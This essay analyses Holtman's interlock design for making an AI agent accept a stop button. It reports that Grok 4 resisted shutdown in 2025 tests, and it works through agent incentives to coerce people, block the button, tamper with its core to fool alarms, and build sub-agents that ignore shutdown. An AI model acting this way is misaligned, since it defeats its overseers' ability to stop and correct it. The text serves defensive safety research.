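DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues released in 2023, learns a world model and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. One output of the model predicts whether an episode will continue. Developers could fix this output at "continue", so that a predicted press of the stop button would never end a generated episode. They would still have to keep the rest of the model from predicting idle motors after a press.

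MuZero would need more extensive changes. It searches possible plans with a learned model, but it also relies on learned estimates of how well those plans will turn out. If people sometimes stopped the machine, estimates based on complete real runs would already include the reward lost to those stops. Developers could leave the stops out of the training data. Holtman thinks this can work, depending on how the system generalises from the remaining data.

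The language models behind many current AI agents fit the design poorly. An ordinary program passes text to the model and carries out the actions in its output, and developers could easily add a stop rule to this program. But the model has no separate L that they could insert into a false planning world, because the same network makes predictions about the button and chooses what to do next. The model also lacks an explicit reward function and planner, so the power limit has no U_p to check. Developers could write in the model's instructions that the button has no effect, but the model might not act on that.

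The developers could also try to train the behaviour directly. Holtman writes that, in theory, training an agent on R^π can reproduce any counterfactual planner, though it may take far too long to be practical. The developers would need to know what the SI agent would do in each training situation, which requires a working planner or a substitute. They would also lose the protection of the hand-written structure. The network would have learned to behave as though the button did nothing, and Yudkowsky's doubts about training a weak system and then making it stronger would fully apply.

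The 2025 shutdown tests examined trained behaviour, and Grok 4 usually resisted even after an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. The tested models had no counterfactual planning world, so the results are not evidence for or against the SI agent. They are in some tension with Holtman's claim that corrigibility in the 2015 sense requires little or no extra engineering in current systems, but Holtman made that claim on the condition that developers avoid certain reinforcement learning methods that make systems hard to verify.

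*Corrigibility Transformation* uses a related idea without requiring a hand-built planning world. It changes the agent's goal using the reward the agent would expect if it could prevent an update to that goal at no cost. In the case of a stop, the paperclip agent would expect 100, the same score that the SI agent gives to leaving its button alone. Developers would still depend on a learned prediction about a hypothetical situation, and they would have to check it even though the agent has little direct experience of such situations.

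Holtman expects that AGI, if anyone builds it, will come from methods that still resemble learning a world model from data, and therefore expects basic corrigibility to take little extra effort. That forecast is more plausible for robots and industrial control, where engineers already separate prediction from planning, than for agents built around a single language model.

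## Whether the interlocks survive tampering, self-modification and successors

Even with a perfect L, the SI agent can have reasons to block its button. The false model removes only the direct incentive.

### Coercion and the race to the button

Designers would immediately create an indirect incentive if they rewarded the agent for keeping people away from the button. Holtman gives a less obvious case, which starts with an ordinary reward for making paperclips. The agent considers threatening to kill everyone who does not help it make more. In its planning world, pressing the button would not stop it, but the people there are models of real people, who believe the button works. They have little reason to give in while they think they can end the threat by pressing it. L therefore predicts that the threat will work better if the agent first blocks access to the button.

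Suppose the paperclip agent can spend one step blocking the button, then use threats to raise its output from 10 paperclips per step to 30. It would make 270 paperclips over the remaining nine steps, compared with 100 over all ten if it left the button alone. A power limit would stop the agent before it begins if set at 150, but not at 300.

The people overseeing the agent can also try to reach the button first. Holtman notes that if they always win this race in the planning world, the agent has no incentive to enter it. "Always" matters here, because the false model makes a failed attempt look cheap. If people win the race and press the button, the agent in the planning world has wasted one step and goes back to work. Let q be the agent's chance of winning. The plan is then worth

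270q + 90(1 − q) = 90 + 180q.

This exceeds 100 once q is above 1/18, or about 5.6%, but it exceeds the power limit of 150 only once q is above 1/3. Between those values the agent tries to block the button without triggering the limit. If the agent succeeded, the limit would still trigger before it made any threats, because U_p would jump to 270. Less profitable coercion would not trigger the limit even then. If threats raised output to only 14 paperclips per step, the plan would be worth 126, which is still enough to motivate the agent.

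What people do after a press can also affect the agent's behaviour. In the July 2020 paper, Holtman simulated this with the input-terminal agent in a second version of the car factory. If people there update the reward function and the factory keeps making petrol cars, they attack it and disable its petrol-car equipment, normally after three steps. The agent obeys the update, so the attack never actually happens. But its balancing term depends on an imagined future in which it ignores the update and the attack reduces its reward. Delaying the update delays that attack, and the agent lobbied for delay at five of the eleven levels of lobbying power Holtman tried, all in the middle of the range. The simulations didn't include the SI agent, but people in its planning world also see a safety control fail.

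If designers can read the planning world's starting state, Holtman suggests giving the modelled people weapons or allies that real people lack, so that the agent expects to lose a fight. He warns that this could make the input-terminal agent more dangerous. The likely reason, judging from the simulation, is that stronger people would do more damage when the terminal failed. Designers could instead delete some of the people's real weapons from the model so that the agent does not prepare for them, and this edit is easier to combine with the input-terminal agent. Both edits require a world model that people can interpret, but the basic SI design does not.

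### Keeping the button in working order

An agent that gains nothing by blocking its stop button also gains nothing by maintaining it. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky argued that an agent with utility indifference gives no weight to a press, so it will tend to design the button out of itself. The SI agent can predict a press, but the button is just as useless in its planning world. Holtman accepted this indifference as a side effect that needs separate measures.

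The agent might take the button apart for its materials. Holtman proposes putting the input terminal far from the factory and keeping a steady supply of spare parts and scrap metal closer by, so that the agent never gains by dismantling the terminal. The same approach would protect a button as long as the supply remained the easier source of materials, which could change if the agent redesigned its factory.

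Neglect is another danger, which Holtman simulated in 2020. The factory's electric-car equipment would break at step 10 unless the agent paused production for maintenance at step 3. The agent was still making petrol cars then and skipped the maintenance, so it could build nothing once the equipment broke. When Holtman added a penalty to the reward function, the agent did the maintenance. Designers could penalise a broken stop button in the same way, but the agent would then have a reason to keep people away in case they damaged it.

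*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* rewards the preservation of the off-switch differently. The agent loses reward if its action changes the probability that the switch works, compared with doing nothing. This discourages sabotage without rewarding the agent for guarding the switch. But the formula would also penalize the agent for repairing a switch that had broken by itself. Thorstad excludes the repair and preservation of safety measures from the scope of the argument, and *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a 2024 forum post, does not try to make the agent maintain its button.

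Even a working button stops only the agent's core. If the agent starts a chemical reaction that it intends to cool at the next step, it has no reason to make the reaction safe to abandon, because its planning world contains no stop. In another of Holtman's 2020 simulations, the input-terminal agent paused production to build new petrol-car equipment just before people switched it to electric cars, and never used the equipment. The agent lost only one step of output, but an unattended reactor could do far more damage. Holtman told one critic that the design is not meant to clean up harm already in progress when people press the button too late.

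### What the proofs about indifference imply

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out what an agent must do for a stop instruction to protect the person giving it. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets these conditions:

- Obedience: the agent and all its sub-agents shut down whenever the person asks.
- Vigilance: the agent's conduct leaves the person able and willing to ask for a shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping.
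- Caution: shutting down does no expected harm.

Such an agent provably has an expected value of at least zero for the person, where zero is a neutral outcome. The caution condition prevents an agent from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to stop it. An agent running an electricity network, for example, might obey a stop instruction at once and still cause a disaster.

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference produces a slightly weaker form of this property, but only under strong assumptions. One is that the agent can still obey whatever it has already done, which is false if it has built machines that ignore the button. Another is that an agent planning to carry on will leave the person vigilant. In their counterexample, the person prefers a shutdown half the time, and manipulating the person raises the agent's reward if it is told to carry on. The agent manipulates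 the person and then obeys. Because the person sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they need, their expected utility is −1/4.

Causal indifference, a variant that Jessica Taylor described in 2016, does better on sub-agents. The agent prepares for an instruction to continue or to stop, while disregarding its own influence on which one it receives. It therefore has a reason to keep its sub-agents stoppable, but it still manipulates the person in the counterexample.

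These proofs do not cover the SI agent. Carey and Everitt list Holtman's 2019 design under utility indifference and do not analyse the 2021 one. The planning world in the 2021 design keeps the real causes of a button press and omits only its effect on the core. The conditions are still a useful test. The core obeys by design, but nothing in the planning world rewards the agent for keeping other machines stoppable or for making itself safe to switch off. If manipulating people earned extra paperclips, the SI agent would have the same reason to do it as the agent in the counterexample.

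### Tampering with the compute core

The SI agent has no direct reason to remove its interlocks, but it could destroy them while pursuing something else. Holtman considers an agent whose reward depends on a sensor that counts finished paperclips. The sensor sends its count to the core's input registers, where the reward function reads it. The agent can raise the count by making paperclips, by altering the sensor, or by breaking into the core and writing a larger number into the registers. If that number could be 10^10000, even a 1% chance of success would give a higher expected reward than making as many paperclips as it could.

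The false model increases this danger. In the planning world, the hand-written part keeps supplying actions whatever happens to the hardware, so the agent expects to keep working after wrecking its own core. Holtman notes that the agent would be mostly indifferent to the parts between the input and output registers, which is where the interlock software runs.

A forecast of 10^10000 would exceed any sensible power limit, so the agent would stop as soon as it found such a plan. Holtman also wants the agent not to choose the plan in the first place, and starts by capping the reward for each step at M, for example 5,000. The most that the agent can then expect from tampering is

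B = M + γM + γ²M + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, B is 500,000. The cap does not change what the agent loses by tampering, since it still gives up production while it breaks in.

Next, Holtman surrounds the sensor and the core with safety zones, monitored by sensors like those in a burglar alarm. The reward for each step becomes

R = min(M, count) − βB × breach,

where "breach" is 1 while the alarm detects an intruder and 0 otherwise, and β is a penalty factor that the designers choose. Suppose β is 200 and the agent has a 99% chance of going undetected. The expected penalty is 1% of 200B, or 2B, which is twice the largest possible gain. At 99.5% the expected penalty equals B, and above that the guarantee lapses. The agent may still leave the core alone, because tampering gains it only the difference between B and what it would earn honestly. If it already earns half the cap, tampering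 pays only above 99.75%.

A larger β would cover even better break-ins, but the agent would then put more into defending the zones against accidental breaches. Holtman warns that those defences could endanger bystanders.

The last of these defences is a decoy button in its own safety zone. Pressing it earns more than B, and the penalty for a detected breach of its zone is larger than that reward but smaller than the penalties for the other zones. An agent that finds an easy way to fool the alarms should therefore go to the decoy first. Pressing the decoy triggers another interlock, which is also missing from the planning world, so the agent has no reason to disable it beforehand. The trap depends on the agent's trick working at the decoy as well as at the core, so a tunnel that happened to lead under the core building would bypass it.

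These calculations use the agent's own predictions, which may be wrong. In an example from 2020, Holtman imagines an agent that paints pink polka dots on one of its robots and drives it into the core building. The learning system has never seen such a robot there, and wrongly predicts only a 0.027% chance per step that the alarm will detect it. With a penalty factor of 200, the expected penalty for each step in the building is 5.4% of B. The robot corrupts the core's software, which then blows up the factory and kills several people.

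Random exploration could also damage an interlock by accident. Holtman would suspend random actions during a breach, but the action that caused the breach might already have done the damage. The 2020 design reduces this risk by putting the core in a separate building with five metres of mostly empty space around it.

### Sub-agents

Protecting the core does not prevent the agent from building a sub-agent, a second machine that might reason better than the agent itself. Holtman calls the general problem of stopping such sub-agents in an emergency "still unsolved".

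The false model covers only the agent's own core. A sub-agent belongs to the surroundings, so an accurate L predicts how it will respond to the button. Suppose the paperclip agent can instantly build a machine that makes 10 paperclips per step for ten steps, and that people will press the button after step 2. A machine that heeds the button would make 20 paperclips and one that ignores it would make 100, so the agent builds the one that ignores it. When people press the button, the agent stops but the machine keeps running.

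In this respect the SI agent is worse than the utility-indifferent agent of 2015. The 2015 agent plans as if nobody will press the button, so it places equal value on a machine that obeys the button and one that ignores it, and leaves out the stop mechanism only to save the effort of including it. The SI agent expects that the button will be pressed and would give up as many as 80 paperclips to have a machine that ignores it.

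Connecting every machine to the button in advance creates a different problem, because it gives the agent a reason to block the button. If a machine that obeys the button is already in the factory, the agent expects 100 paperclips from its own work and 20 from the machine, for a total of 120. Blocking the button takes the agent one step, which reduces its own output to 90, but the machine keeps running and makes 100, for a total of 190.

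Designers could avoid this by supplying machines that need a command from the agent's core for every step. Such machines would keep running in the planning world, where the core never stops, but in the real world they would stop when the core does. However, the agent would have no reason to build its own machines this way if independent ones took fewer resources.

A participant in the discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* put a similar case to defenders of Holtman's 2019 design. At the start, an agent must choose between two machines. One makes petrol cars forever, and the other makes petrol cars until somebody presses the button, then electric cars. The participant claimed that Holtman's agent would actively prefer the machine that ignores the button, but gave no proof and was less confident about a second version of the agent. The claim conflicts with Holtman's statement that the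 design meets the 2015 requirement on sub-agents.

The SI agent fails the test, whether or not the 2019 agent does. Suppose it makes one car per step, scoring 2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car, and people press the button after step 6 of 25 to switch it to electric cars. A machine that ignores the button would score 50, compared with 31 for one that obeys it.

The power limit offers partial protection because U_p includes what the agent expects its sub-agents to earn. An agent that planned to keep working and add the machine making 10 paperclips per step would expect 200 in total, so a limit of 150 would stop it before it built anything. A machine making 4 per step would bring the total to only 140, so the agent could build it, and the machine would keep running after the agent stopped. Holtman points out a worse case, in which U_p passes the limit only once the sub-agent is running,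 perhaps because the sub-agent improved itself in a way that L had not predicted. The interlock then stops the main agent but not the sub-agent.

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* tries to give the agent a reason to build obedient machines. It divides the agent into two planners. One pursues the task and plans as if nobody will press the button, while the other values shutdown and plans as if somebody will. Either can veto an action in favour of a default, so the shutdown planner should reject a machine that would resist being stopped. One reader objected that this planner might also reject useful investments, such as giving up 1 now to gain 10 at every later step. The reply was that this depends on how designers write the shutdown planner's utility function, which the post leaves open.

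*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead has every sub-agent inherit the main agent's safety rewards. In its mathematical model, the action that creates a sub-agent also gives it these rewards. Developers could perhaps enforce this rule on copies of a program, but it is harder to see how they would enforce it on a machine that the agent builds from parts.

### The risk that remains

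Holtman accepts that some risk will always remain, and compares deciding how much protection is enough to designing a bridge. Bridge designers may allow a steel beam to carry only a third of the load it could bear. That factor of three covers measured variation in the steel and uncertainties that nobody can calculate. Holtman expects a learning agent's interactions with people to be harder to predict than a bridge's interactions with the wind. Bridge designers can also draw on long experience, while choosing a penalty factor of 200 means guessing how well an agent could fool its alarms.

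Holtman wants a powerful agent to have several independent protections, but his three interlocks are not fully independent. They all work by changing the same mode in the same core, so damage to that core could disable all three. If a sub-agent ignores the button, the time limit and the power limit do not stop it either.

Checking a modified agent or a successor afterwards also has limits. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no general procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent could ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, a question that Alan Turing showed no program can answer for all programs. This result does not rule out a proof about one agent with a known structure, and the paper also shows that checking an agent over a fixed number of steps is feasible. The SI agent runs for a limited time, but its sub-agents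 have no such limit. The result therefore supports Holtman's advice not to build systems that can rewrite their whole reasoning, because people could no longer rely on what they had proved about the original system.

People can also stop the agent from outside. Carey and Everitt's model includes a command, such as pulling a robot's plug, that takes effect whatever the agent decides. Such a stop would work even if the interlock software had failed, but the SI agent has a reason to prevent it, and the stop would not affect machines with their own power supply.
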